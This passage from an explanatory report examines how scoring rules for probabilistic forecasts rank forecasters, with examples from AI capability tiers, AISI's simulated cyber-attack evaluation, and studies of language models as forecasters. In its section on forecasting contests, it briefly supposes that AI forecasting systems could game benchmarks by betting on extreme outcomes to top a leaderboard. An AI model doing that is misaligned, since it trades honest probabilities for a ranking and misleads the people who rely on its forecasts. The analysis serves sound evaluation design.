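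Two-peaked forecasts are realistic for AI evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in some attempts and stopped after about 18 steps on average in the rest, so a forecaster might reasonably expect a similar model either to stall in the middle or to finish. If that model stopped at step 25, the RPS would penalize the forecast fairly lightly, because step 25 lies between the two peaks.

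Whether this is a fault depends on the forecast's purpose. The forecaster who ruled out High didn't help anyone preparing specifically for a High model. But for someone deciding whether to prepare for High or above, a 50% chance of reaching that level was a poor forecast whether the model turned out to be High or Critical, and the RPS penalises it equally either way.

### Caution and noise

Scoring rules also differ in which errors they penalise more. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compared pairs of forecasts with equal and opposite errors. For example, suppose the true chance of passing a gate is 70%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 50%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. The more cautious 50% forecast has the better expected log score, at 0.693 against 0.764 (lower is better). The more confident 90% forecast does better under the spherical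 score, on which the pseudospherical family is based.

The log score can rank a more cautious forecast above a slightly more accurate one. For example, it gives 50% a better score than 87%, although 87% is closer to the truth.

Machete recommends choosing a score according to which mistake does more harm. For forecasts of drought in the UK he prefers the log score, because water companies that underestimate the risk may not restrict use in time. For extreme inflation he prefers the spherical score, because an exaggerated forecast could cause panic buying. The Critical tier is more like the drought, since underestimating its chance would do more harm than exaggerating it. If the true chance is 10%, the log score gives a forecast of 15% a better expected score than one of 5%.

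This is an argument for using logarithms, but not for using a local score. The CRPS, RPS and Brier score all use squared gaps, so they penalise equal and opposite errors equally. A score that used logarithms at each gate would favour caution there without being local.

A Metaculus staff member has objected that local scores probably add noise on questions about quantities, despite their better theoretical properties. The same person finds local scores more intuitive but says that most forecasters seem to disagree.

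A long evaluation illustrates the objection. One forecaster gives a model a 4% chance of stopping at step 18 and a 4% chance of stopping at step 19. Another gives 6% and 2%, perhaps only because they divided up a range differently, and otherwise agrees with the first. If the model stops at step 18, the second forecaster's log score is better by 0.41, and if it stops at step 19, it is worse by 0.69. If both forecasters put the chance of reaching step 19 at about 50%, their RPS would differ by only 0.02 in either case.

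Such accidents are much less likely with three tiers. The test of A and B also showed that the RPS can be the noisier score when there are only a few stages.

### Why no score has both properties

With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper score is both local and sensitive to distance, because the log score, which ignores distance, is essentially the only strictly proper local score. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits this 1979 theorem to José Bernardo. Bröcker and Smith (2006) state a similar result for continuous outcomes.

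The main step of the proof is short if the score is smooth. Let *f*(*p*) be the score for giving probability *p* to the outcome that occurs, and let *f*′ be its slope. A forecaster who believes the probabilities *q* must gain nothing by moving a little probability from stage *i* to stage *j*. The effects on the expected score cancel only if

q(i) × f′(q(i)) = q(j) × f′(q(j)).

With three stages, a forecaster can keep the same probability for stage 1 while shifting probability between stages 2 and 3. The left side of the equation then stays the same for stage 1, so it must also stay the same for stage 2 as that stage's probability changes. So *q* × *f*′(*q*) is a constant, which must be negative because lower scores are better. If we call it −*c*, then *f*′(*q*) = −*c*/*q*, so *f*(*q*) must be −*c* ln *q* plus a constant.

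The argument doesn't work with two stages, because one probability determines the other. Many strictly proper scores for yes/no questions, including the Brier score, are local in this sense.

*Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* also studies a looser kind of locality, in which a score may also use the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. This allows other proper scores, but they don't necessarily reward near misses. One such score takes each pair of neighbouring stages that includes the true one, and applies the log score to the forecast for that pair alone. In the running example, it gives A 0.71 and B 0.28. B does better because the score ignores the 35% that B put on passing no gates, an outcome that isn't next to the true one.

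### Adding up log scores over the gates

A scorer can take order into account by using the ranked logarithmic score, which keeps the logarithm but gives up locality. It adds −ln r(k) for each gate the model passed and −ln(1 − r(k)) for each gate it did not. *Generalization of information-based concepts in forecast verification* (Tödter and Ahrens, 2012) describes it as the counterpart of the RPS and introduces a continuous version as the counterpart of the CRPS. Unlike the gate-by-gate version of the ordinary log score, the ranked logarithmic score uses reach probabilities and includes every gate.

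The ranked logarithmic score is strictly proper. Like the RPS, it always gives a better score to a forecast that is closer at some gates and no further away at any other, so it favours A over B. Unlike the RPS, it favours D over C, by 0.80 to 0.86. In the test with ten models, it gives the right forecaster the better score 91% of the time, whether that is A or B. The average for the RPS is 89%, and the figure for the ordinary log score is 95%.

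Like the RPS, the ranked score can favour a forecaster who gave no probability to the true stage. If a model turns out to be High, a forecaster who split their probability evenly between below High and Critical scores 1.39, which is better than the score of anyone who ruled out below High and gave High less than 25%. Under the RPS, that threshold is about 29%.

The ranked score gives more weight than the RPS to decision-makers whose safeguards are very cheap or very expensive compared with the harm they guard against.

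### How the arguments apply to capability tiers

The decision argument is strong for tiers because developers attach precautions to thresholds, as OpenAI does at High and Critical. Suppose two forecasters each gave Astra a 10% chance of reaching Critical in cybersecurity, but one put the remaining 90% on High and the other put it below High. If the outcome is Critical, both get a log score of 2.30. Yet only the first forecast gave OpenAI good reason to prepare safeguards before deployment. The ranked logarithmic score reflects this difference, giving the first forecaster 2.30 and the second a worse score of 4.61.

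The way companies assign tiers is another reason to give some credit for near misses. A forecaster can judge a model correctly and still fail to predict a precautionary decision, such as OpenAI's rating of Astra in biology. Honest forecasters can partly protect themselves under the log score by splitting their probability between the two tiers. But the log score gives no more credit for missing by one tier than for missing by two, even though a borderline company decision is much more likely to explain the smaller miss.

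The case for equal weights is weaker. The RPS matches users' losses only if the costs of safeguards are spread evenly between zero and the full cost of the harm. Precautions against a Critical model may cost far less than the harm they could prevent, in which case the RPS would give too little weight to the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance. The ranked logarithmic score gives that difference more weight and also favours caution.

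Wheatcroft's case is strongest when the aim is to find out who understands AI progress best. New tier assignments are rare, so a score that needs fewer outcomes has an advantage. However, the score's guarantee holds only if one forecaster is exactly or nearly right, and AI forecasters may all misjudge the pace of progress.

For a multi-step evaluation, the exact stage a model reaches can matter more than the gates. A team that wants to redesign AISI's 32-step attack needs to know where models stall, so a forecast that gives the actual step little probability is not much use, even if it gave the steps on either side a high probability. A model may also pass or fail many of the later gates together. Both points favour the ordinary log score, although the evaluator should check that small differences between neighbouring steps don't decide the result.

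## How much does the choice of score change who comes out ahead?

On a single yes/no question, the Brier, log and spherical scores always rank forecasters in the same order, because all three improve as the probability a forecaster gave to the true answer rises. The rankings can differ on questions with three or more possible outcomes, or when scores are averaged over several questions.

### High correlations, large individual moves

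Bickel compared the Brier and log scores on five years of midterm exams at Stanford University, taken by 1,030 students. Each exam had 15 multiple-choice questions, and students gave a probability to each of four answers. Total Brier scores and total log scores ranked the students almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991. On individual questions, the correlation ranged from 0.906 to 0.999. On one question, switching from the log score to the Brier score would have moved a tenth of the students down by at least 21% of the places in the class.

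Two scores can produce highly correlated rankings and still rank some forecasters very differently, because the correlation averages over everybody. In a 1970 experiment by Staël von Holstein, 30 people forecast the weather in three to eight categories, and he concluded that the different scores ranked them in essentially the same way. Bickel reanalyzed the data and found a correlation of 0.876 between the Brier and log rankings, but switching from the log score to the Brier score would have moved one person up 11 places and another down nine.

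Rankings under different scores differ more as the number of outcomes grows. In Bickel's simulations with 200 forecasters, the correlation between the Brier and log rankings was 0.983 with four outcomes and 0.956 with eight. Switching from log to Brier moved the tenth of forecasters who fell furthest down by at least 6.9% of the places in the ranking with four outcomes and at least 11.1% with eight. The choice of score should therefore affect the ranking less for a scale with three tiers than for a simulated attack with 32 steps.

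The choice of score can also change rankings a lot on yes/no questions if there are few of them. Merkle and Steyvers found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier and log rankings of ten people who answered the same 21 questions. One person's extreme forecasts took them from third place to last, and four others moved by four places each.

Merkle and Steyvers also tried less familiar scores. In the *beta family* of scores, a decision threshold *t* gets a weight of

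*t*^(α − 1) × (1 − *t*)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If β is larger than α, low thresholds get more weight than high ones.

They used these scores to compare the average forecast of a crowd with those of 624 of its members, who had each answered at least eight questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%). Under a score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333 (53%). In these data, "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change but did badly when something changed, and the second score penalises that mistake heavily.

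Switching from Brier to log would not have exposed this weakness, because the average beat just over 80% of the individuals whenever α and β were equal, as they are for both scores. The same could happen with forecasts of the Critical tier, where "yes" also means a change and low thresholds matter if safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. However, the score that exposed the weakness barely distinguishes between forecasts of 70% and 100%.

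### When more capable models make worse forecasts

Changing the score can even reverse the relationship between a language model's general capability and how well it forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this using FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. Language models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities up to 210 turns later.

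For each quantity, the models gave five *quantiles*, which are values that the outcome should fall below 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time. Merrill and colleagues joined these into a full distribution and scored it with the CRPS. They also asked yes/no questions about the same worlds, such as whether a treasury would be larger than at turn 60, and scored the answers with the Brier score. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

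More capable models tended to get better CRPS scores on forecasts 30 turns ahead, with a correlation of +0.67 (positive means that more capable models scored better). At 210 turns they tended to get worse scores, with a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models and a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. On the yes/no questions, more capable models tended to score better, with a correlation of +0.45 across 27 models.

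The interval almost reaches zero, and many of the models are closely related. However, when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the CRPS correlation strengthened to −0.68. They also checked whether the difference between the two kinds of question explained the reversal. For the four quantities that often fell during a game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), they used the quantile forecasts to calculate the probability that each quantity would exceed its median across the simulated worlds. The correlation was +0.50 for the resulting Brier scores and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts.

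The cause is in the upper tail of the forecasts. The CRPS can be split into a loss for each quantile, called the *pinball loss*. For the 90th percentile, this loss is 0.9 for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every unit it falls short. On the four quantities that often fell, the correlation between capability and this loss went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns, while the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat. More capable models recognised growth and raised their upper quantiles accordingly, so when the growth ended, those quantiles were far above the outcome.

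A simplified example shows how the Brier score and the CRPS can rank two forecasters differently. Suppose a quantity crashes to 50. One forecaster had given a 60% probability to 50 and 40% to 400, and another had given 70% to 50 and 30% to 4,000. If the question is whether the quantity will exceed 200, the second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.16, where lower is better). The first forecaster has the better CRPS, which adds up the squared error across every threshold. The first forecaster's error is 0.16 for every unit between 50 and 400, or 56 in total, and the second's is 0.09 for every unit between 50 and 4,000, or about 356.

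At 210 turns, only 61% of outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but when growth broke, their forecasts overshot by so much that the error outweighed this improvement.

### Epidemics, straight lines and influenza

To find out what triggers the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health intervention made cases fall. The models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and the CRPS was −0.62 for these epidemics and +0.61 for series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. An appendix describes the straight-line result as null, but neither version shows a reversal. A crash without accelerating growth before it is therefore not enough to cause the reversal.

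The reversal also appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, with correlations from −0.54 to −0.67. Some errors were enormous. In its forecast of 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that currency reform might stop the inflation, but gave a median about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues chose these three cases because the growth was known to have ended, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

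Their measles data are a better test because they include every US outbreak season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, severe or mild. Across 1,339 combinations of state and season, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. The influenza correlations did not reverse. They were +0.14 on modern data and +0.22 on historical data with only seven models, and neither differed significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues point out that even the most explosive influenza epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how steep growth has to be before the problem appears.

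The measles data also show that a threshold must be very high to reveal the problem. At 16 weeks, the CRPS correlation was −0.40, but more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds that Merrill and colleagues tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Most of the extra loss must therefore have come from higher thresholds. Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluators add the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at high thresholds. Given their measles results, those thresholds would need to be above the 90th percentile.

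Unbounded scores have the opposite weakness, because a few forecasts can determine the average. In a separate experiment with 100 artificial epidemics, Merrill and colleagues compared the raw version of Llama 3.1 70B with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version's median CRPS was only 19% worse, but its mean was worse by a factor of more than 10^17.

### What the later benchmark changed

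The simulated worlds became a public benchmark. *ForecastBench-Sim*, a June workshop paper by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), still reports different winners under the two scores. Of nine models, GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score and o3 had the best average CRPS.

*ForecastBench-Sim* by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), a longer paper from November with the same main title, no longer finds the reversal in FreeCiv. It tested 24 models and replayed each game 1,000 times from turn 60 to compare forecasts with a distribution of outcomes. On questions about quantities, the correlation between capability and the CRPS was +0.59 and was positive at every horizon.

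The November version used different models, a wider range of quantities and a maximum horizon of 150 turns instead of 210. It also scaled the errors separately for each type of question. The paper does not cite the May study, and it is unclear which change removed the reversal. The May result now looks specific to certain quantities, horizons and models rather than true of capable models in general. It still shows that two proper scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts.

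The November paper confirms that models usually set their upper quantiles too low. Outcomes should exceed a 75th percentile forecast 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead they did so 55.8% of the time. For measles at 20 weeks, the figure was 82.3%. This is compatible with the huge overshoots in the May study, since a forecaster can be slightly too low most of the time and far too high occasionally.

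The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of score. Lee and colleagues divided the yes/no questions about FreeCiv into rare events, with a true probability of at most 5%, and mid-range events, with a probability between 5% and 95%. The model rankings on the two groups had a correlation of −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 came first on rare events and 22nd on mid-range ones, while Gemini 3 Flash came 18th on rare events and first on mid-range ones. Models that generally gave low probabilities did well on the rare events and badly on the mid-range ones.

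Lee and colleagues used a log-type score for the rare events and a Brier-type score for the rest, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. When they applied both scores to all 3,000 yes/no questions about a simulated city, the correlations with capability were similar, at 0.80 and 0.82. A list of AI milestones could have the same problem. If nearly all the milestones are unlikely, forecasters who rarely expect anything to happen will look skilled.

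### Asking about only one tier

A question about whether a model will reach High or above also tests a single threshold. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% to High or above and 60% to Critical, another gives 60% to High or above and 5% to Critical, and the model reaches High but not Critical. The first forecaster scores better on this question because it doesn't count their 60% forecast for Critical.

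| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, High or above | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, Critical | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| RPS | 0.45 | 0.1625 |

Anyone who asked only about High or above would prefer the first forecaster and would not see that this forecaster overestimated the chance of Critical. Adding a question about Critical is enough to reveal the overestimate.

Tiers limit how much a forecaster can lose on an extreme forecast. No stage lies above Critical, and each gate can take away at most one point, so no tier forecast can miss as badly as a forecast of 4,000 when the outcome is 50. The risk is greater for the quantities behind the tiers. For example, AISI estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, and that growth might slow down. Forecasts of 200 hours and 20,000 hours get the same score on a yes/no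 question about whether that length will pass 100 hours.

The CRPS would distinguish them, but the size of the gap would depend heavily on the scale. When the quantity crashed to 50, the second forecaster's CRPS was more than six times the first's. If the quantity were measured in doublings, the second forecaster would score 0.57 and the first 0.48, so the second would still do worse, but only by about a fifth.

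### One model trained on five scores

A score can also change the forecasts themselves if a model learns from it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B separately on five strictly proper scores, using the same 7,076 yes/no questions about news events each time. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made answers more likely if they scored better than the average of the eight.

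The five scores were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family. Beta(2,8), with α = 2 and β = 8, gives most weight to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to thresholds near 50%. Turtel and colleagues then tested each version on 965 new questions, with five answers per question. In the table below, *calibration error* is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands. Lower is better for every measure except AUC, where higher is better.

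| Training score | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Switching between the Brier and log scores swaps the top two versions and leaves the order of the other four unchanged. On the Brier score, the Brier-trained version leads the log-trained one by 0.0005, about a fortieth of its lead over the untrained model.

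The top two versions each came first on the score they were trained on, but the others did not. The version trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained versions. We can't infer from a score's strict propriety how quickly a model will learn to produce honest probabilities.

The table uses one training run per score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the ranking of the two on the Brier score reversed.

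| Average of three runs | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on log | 0.1651 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Trained on Brier | 0.1662 | 0.524 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

The three Brier-trained runs had Brier scores from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a range about nine times as wide as the original gap of 0.0005. The Brier-trained version's AUC advantage also disappeared. The log-trained version kept its lead on the log score and calibration error, although three runs are very few.

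The ranking also depended on how many answers Turtel and colleagues used per question. In the original comparison, the Beta(2,8) version came first on both the Brier and log scores when they used one answer. The Brier-trained version led on both when they took the median of five.

A more stable difference appeared when the forecasts' errors were separated into bias, noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and missing information. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained runs captured more information about the outcomes, and the log-trained runs had less bias and noise. The Brier-trained model could therefore be more useful to someone who combines several answers, which cancels some of the noise, and the log-trained model to someone who acts on a single answer.

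### Close and distant competitors

When two models perform similarly, the choice of score can easily change which one ranks higher, but so can the random seed or the number of answers. Calling the log-trained and Brier-trained models tied on the Brier score would be more accurate than naming a winner.

Larger gaps between models usually remain under a different score. Four of the five trained versions beat the untrained model on all five scores. The exception, the Beta(8,8) version, had a significantly better Brier score than the untrained model but a worse Beta(2,8) score (0.109 against 0.107). A clear lead can disappear if the new score gives more weight to a range of probabilities where the leader is weak.

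An evaluator can check whether the choice of score could change the ranking of two forecasters by calculating each one's average loss at every decision threshold. If one forecaster has a lower loss at all thresholds, every strictly proper score for yes/no questions will put that forecaster ahead. If each does better at some thresholds, the order depends on how the score weights those thresholds. For staged milestones, the evaluator can repeat the check at each gate.

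## How can a forecaster raise a score without knowing more?

A strictly proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters answer a fixed set of questions and want a good average score. In practice, they may compete for a prize, choose which questions to answer, or look up what other people think. Each of these can improve a forecaster's result without better knowledge of AI.

A forecaster can raise a score without knowing more by exploiting a weakness in the scoring formula, the contest or the question set. The formula may give a better expected score for reporting a probability the forecaster doesn't believe. The contest may award its prize for something other than a good expected score. In the question set, some questions may be easier than others or come with an answer to copy. Replacing the Brier score with the log score can't fix a badly designed contest.

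### Playing for first place

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one prize. The first forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks is 20% likely. If the first reports anything above 0.9 instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

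In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, even though the scoring rule is proper.

The incentive is much stronger when outcomes are correlated, as AI milestones may be if they all depend on the same pace of progress. Suppose ten yes/no milestones each have a probability of 0.6. An honest forecaster says 0.6 for all of them, and a gambler says 1. If *k* milestones happen, the honest forecaster's total Brier score is 3.6 − 0.2*k* and the gambler's is 10 − *k*. The gambler gets the better (lower) score if nine or ten happen and ties if eight do.

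| How the milestones resolve | Gambler wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.6% | 12% |
| Progress is fast (each has a probability of 0.9) or slow (0.3), with equal chances | 37% | 10% |
| All ten happen or none does | 60% | 0% |

The gambler's expected score is 0.40 per milestone in every row, much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.24. Correlation doesn't change the expected scores, but it makes extreme totals more common, and a prize for first place rewards extreme totals.

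In the middle row, a more careful gambler could do even better by assuming fast progress and giving every milestone a probability of 0.9. This forecaster beats the honest one 47% of the time and has an expected score of 0.33.

The log score doesn't remove the problem, because the contest itself creates it. A gambler who forecasts 0.99 would still beat the honest forecaster 4.6% of the time if the milestones are independent and 60% of the time if they resolve together.

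In a larger field, exaggerating can raise a forecaster's chance of winning even when milestones are independent. Suppose nine rivals all say 0.6 for each of ten milestones. A tenth forecaster who also says 0.6 has a one in ten chance of the prize. By saying 0.61, they win outright whenever seven or more milestones happen, which is 38% of the time. The change adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier score. If the ten milestones instead all happen or all fail to happen, and the field includes one gambler who always says 1 and another who always says 0, one of the two will have a perfect score and no honest forecaster can win.

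Some contest winners have described choosing their predictions to improve their chance of placing well. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games, who modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to maximize the "probability of winning" and preferred predictions that few competitors shared.

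Paleka and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks can reward the same behaviour. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about 2025 depended on the US presidential election. A system that treated one election result as certain would have had a good chance of topping the benchmark, much better than a system that averaged over both results. Such a bet doesn't have to be deliberate. If developers test many systems with different biases, the winner may be the one whose bias happened to match events. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems bet in this way, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with each other.

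One recommended safeguard is to test forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that one shared event can't determine every result. For AI milestones, those periods would have to be long enough for the pace of progress to differ between them.

Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under one common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But more advanced ways of combining forecasts usually beat the simple average, and they can use honest reports. Someone who relies on a single forecaster's probability of Critical has no other forecasts to offset the exaggeration.

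### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. With a limited number of possible outcomes and an unlimited number of possible reports, some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. They therefore propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). With *n* forecasters and one yes/no question,

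chance of winning = (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / *n*.

The forecasters' chances of winning add up to 1, and each forecaster can influence only their own Brier score in the formula. They therefore maximise their chance of winning by minimising their expected Brier score, which they do by reporting their true probabilities. With several questions, each forecaster's chance is the average of their chances on the individual questions, and honest reporting still maximises it however strongly the outcomes are correlated.

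However, the best forecaster often loses. In a field of *n*, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time against a field of 100. A second version, I-ELF, reduces this noise by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The table shows how often the honest forecaster would beat the gambler in the ten-milestone example, counting a tie as half a win.

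| How the contest picks a winner | Independent milestones | All resolve together |
|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score | 89% | 40% |
| ELF | 58% | 58% |
| I-ELF | 69% | 58% |

The ordinary contest is better than either lottery at identifying the honest forecaster when the milestones are independent, but worse than both when the milestones resolve together.

However, I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are independent. If all ten milestones resolve together, someone who believes 0.6 can raise their chance of beating the gambler from 58% to 62% by reporting 0.7. ELF doesn't have this weakness, but it stays noisy no matter how many questions the organiser adds.

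Neither lottery works with the log score, because its unlimited penalty can't be turned into a probability. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honest forecasting the best strategy can always give the better chance of winning to the forecaster with the better expected log score.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) improved the estimate of how many events the lottery method needs. That number still grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters, while in an ordinary contest among honest forecasters it grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. The paper also introduced another randomised contest that achieves logarithmic growth, but its incentives keep forecasters only approximately honest.

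Correlation also makes the task harder for that contest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) allows each event to be strongly correlated with up to *b* others. Its guarantee requires a number of events that grows with *b*², so doubling *b* quadruples the number required. A contest on AI milestones that all depend on one pace of progress could need far more events than anyone has.

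Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, write that, as far as they know, nobody has used either kind of randomised contest in a meaningful competition. They propose a method without a lottery, which scores each forecast by its distance from a combination of the most accurate other participants' forecasts instead of its distance from the outcome. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. The ordinary Brier score treats a forecast of 6% as a large error, but this method might compare it with a combined forecast of 4% and treat the error as small.

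Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on 1,683 people who had each answered the same 50 questions in a 2023 contest. People's scores under the new method predicted their later Brier scores on other questions better than their earlier Brier scores did. The past data could not show whether the method would make people more honest, and the researchers did not prove that it would.

Their theory also assumes independent questions. In the ten-milestone example, if all ten milestones are reached, the gamblers are the most accurate participants, and the method would then score everyone by how close their forecasts were to the gamblers' forecasts.

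Organisers can also weaken the incentive by sharing the prize more widely. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a system in which each forecaster with a positive total score receives a share of the prize money proportional to the square of that score. The rules describe this as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

Squaring a forecaster's total score rewards risk, because the expected square equals the square of the expected total plus the variance. With *N* independent questions, the squared expected total grows with *N*² but the variance only with *N*, so the gain from risk hardly matters in a long tournament. If all the questions resolve the same way, the variance also grows with *N*², and the gain from risk remains significant however many there are. Metaculus usually changes a question's weight when it finds the question highly correlated with others.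 Separate questions about each gate on one scale would be obvious candidates for reweighting.

### Choosing which questions to answer

Forecasters can improve their unweighted average Brier score by answering only questions about unlikely events, since even someone who knows only the base rates gets good (low) scores on them. The weakness is in the question set, because the score still rewards honesty on every question a forecaster answers.

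Good Judgment Open compares each forecaster with the crowd to reduce the advantage of answering only easy questions. Its *relative Brier score* is the forecaster's Brier score minus the median score of everyone who had a forecast on the question, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If the crowd knows the base rates, a forecaster who knows only those rates gets about zero, whether they answer all the questions or only the easy ones.

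A skipped question also scores zero, and the site adds up the scores instead of averaging them, so forecasters can improve their totals by skipping any question on which they expect to do worse than the crowd. The total also depends on how many questions a person answers. Someone who beats the crowd by 0.01 on each of 200 questions gets −2, which is a better score than the −1 given to someone who beats it by 0.05 on each of 20 questions.

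Metaculus's *peer score* is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the other forecasters on the question, multiplied by 100. The site reverses the usual sign so that higher is better. If three people assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 to the true outcome, their peer scores are about −40, +10 and +30. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so an easy question offers no automatic advantage.

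Metaculus first ranked people by their average peer score. In an account of its design choices, it reports that the apparent winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then tried a minimum of 30 questions, but all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Its final rule adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40, so a person with an average of +60 on five questions gets 7.5.

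Average scores can also discourage good forecasters from answering more questions. If someone has an average of +20 and expects +10 on a new question, answering it would lower their average, even though their forecast would probably be better than most people's. Metaculus has considered letting users decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether it will count towards their average. Users could then contribute without hurting their rank, but they would also regain some freedom to choose favourable questions.

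Tournament totals avoid this problem the same way Good Judgment Open's do, by adding up the scores and giving zero for a skipped question.

### Choosing when to forecast

If a site scored only the last forecast before a question closed, people could improve their scores by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious. Good Judgment Open instead scores each person's forecast daily, carrying it forward until they change it. It then multiplies their average difference from the crowd by the share of days on which they had a forecast. Lower scores are better, so someone who beats the crowd by an average of 0.02 over all 100 days of a question, scoring −0.02, does better than someone who beats it by 0.05 but forecasts for only the last 10 days, scoring −0.005.

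The site also doesn't let people withdraw forecasts, since they could otherwise delete the ones that were going badly. Metaculus likewise averages scores over a question's lifetime and gives a person a score of zero for the time before their first forecast.

These rules reward people who have time to follow the news. Metaculus acknowledges that someone with good judgement can score poorly because they forgot to update. For some purposes it uses a *spot score*, which counts only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. This is a better way to compare AI systems if some run every day and others only once.

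Averaging scores over time can give forecasters an incentive to exaggerate when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question asks whether a model will pass a gate within two months. The chance that it passes is 20% in the first month and, if it hasn't passed by then, 20% in the second, so an honest forecaster starts at 36%.

If the scorer averages scores over the months the question was open, the first forecast makes up the whole score when the model passes in month one and half of it otherwise. Early passes therefore count double, so the forecaster would do best to start at 47%. Scoring only the milestones that happened causes a stronger version of the same distortion.

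Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole scheduled period and scoring the time after an early resolution as zero. Each month then has the same weight whatever happens, and the best opening forecast is again 36%. Good Judgment Open closes such questions when the event happens and averages the daily scores up to the day before, which appears to leave the incentive to exaggerate in place. The scoring method itself creates this incentive, because exaggeration improves the expected score even when nobody else is competing.

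### Dividing by a baseline's score

Skill scores that divide by the baseline's score can encourage *hedging*, which means reporting something other than what you believe. In a second paper from 1973, Murphy showed that two versions of these scores do so. Calculating skill separately for each forecast can encourage a great deal of hedging, while dividing the average Brier score of a whole collection of forecasts by the baseline's average generally encourages only a little.

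Suppose the baseline probability of reaching Critical is 10% and a forecaster believes it is 30%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.81 if the model reaches Critical and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes an error 81 times as costly when the model falls short. With skill calculated for a single forecast, the best report is

(0.3/0.81) / (0.3/0.81 + 0.7/0.01) = 0.005.

To raise the score, the forecaster should therefore say 0.5% instead of 30%. That incentive would be dangerous for anyone who wants early warning of a rare capability.

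Under the collective version, a forecaster with the same belief about ten independent models gets the best expected score by reporting about 15% for each. With 100 models, the best report is about 29%, consistent with Murphy's finding that the collective version is nearly proper for 100 or more forecasts.

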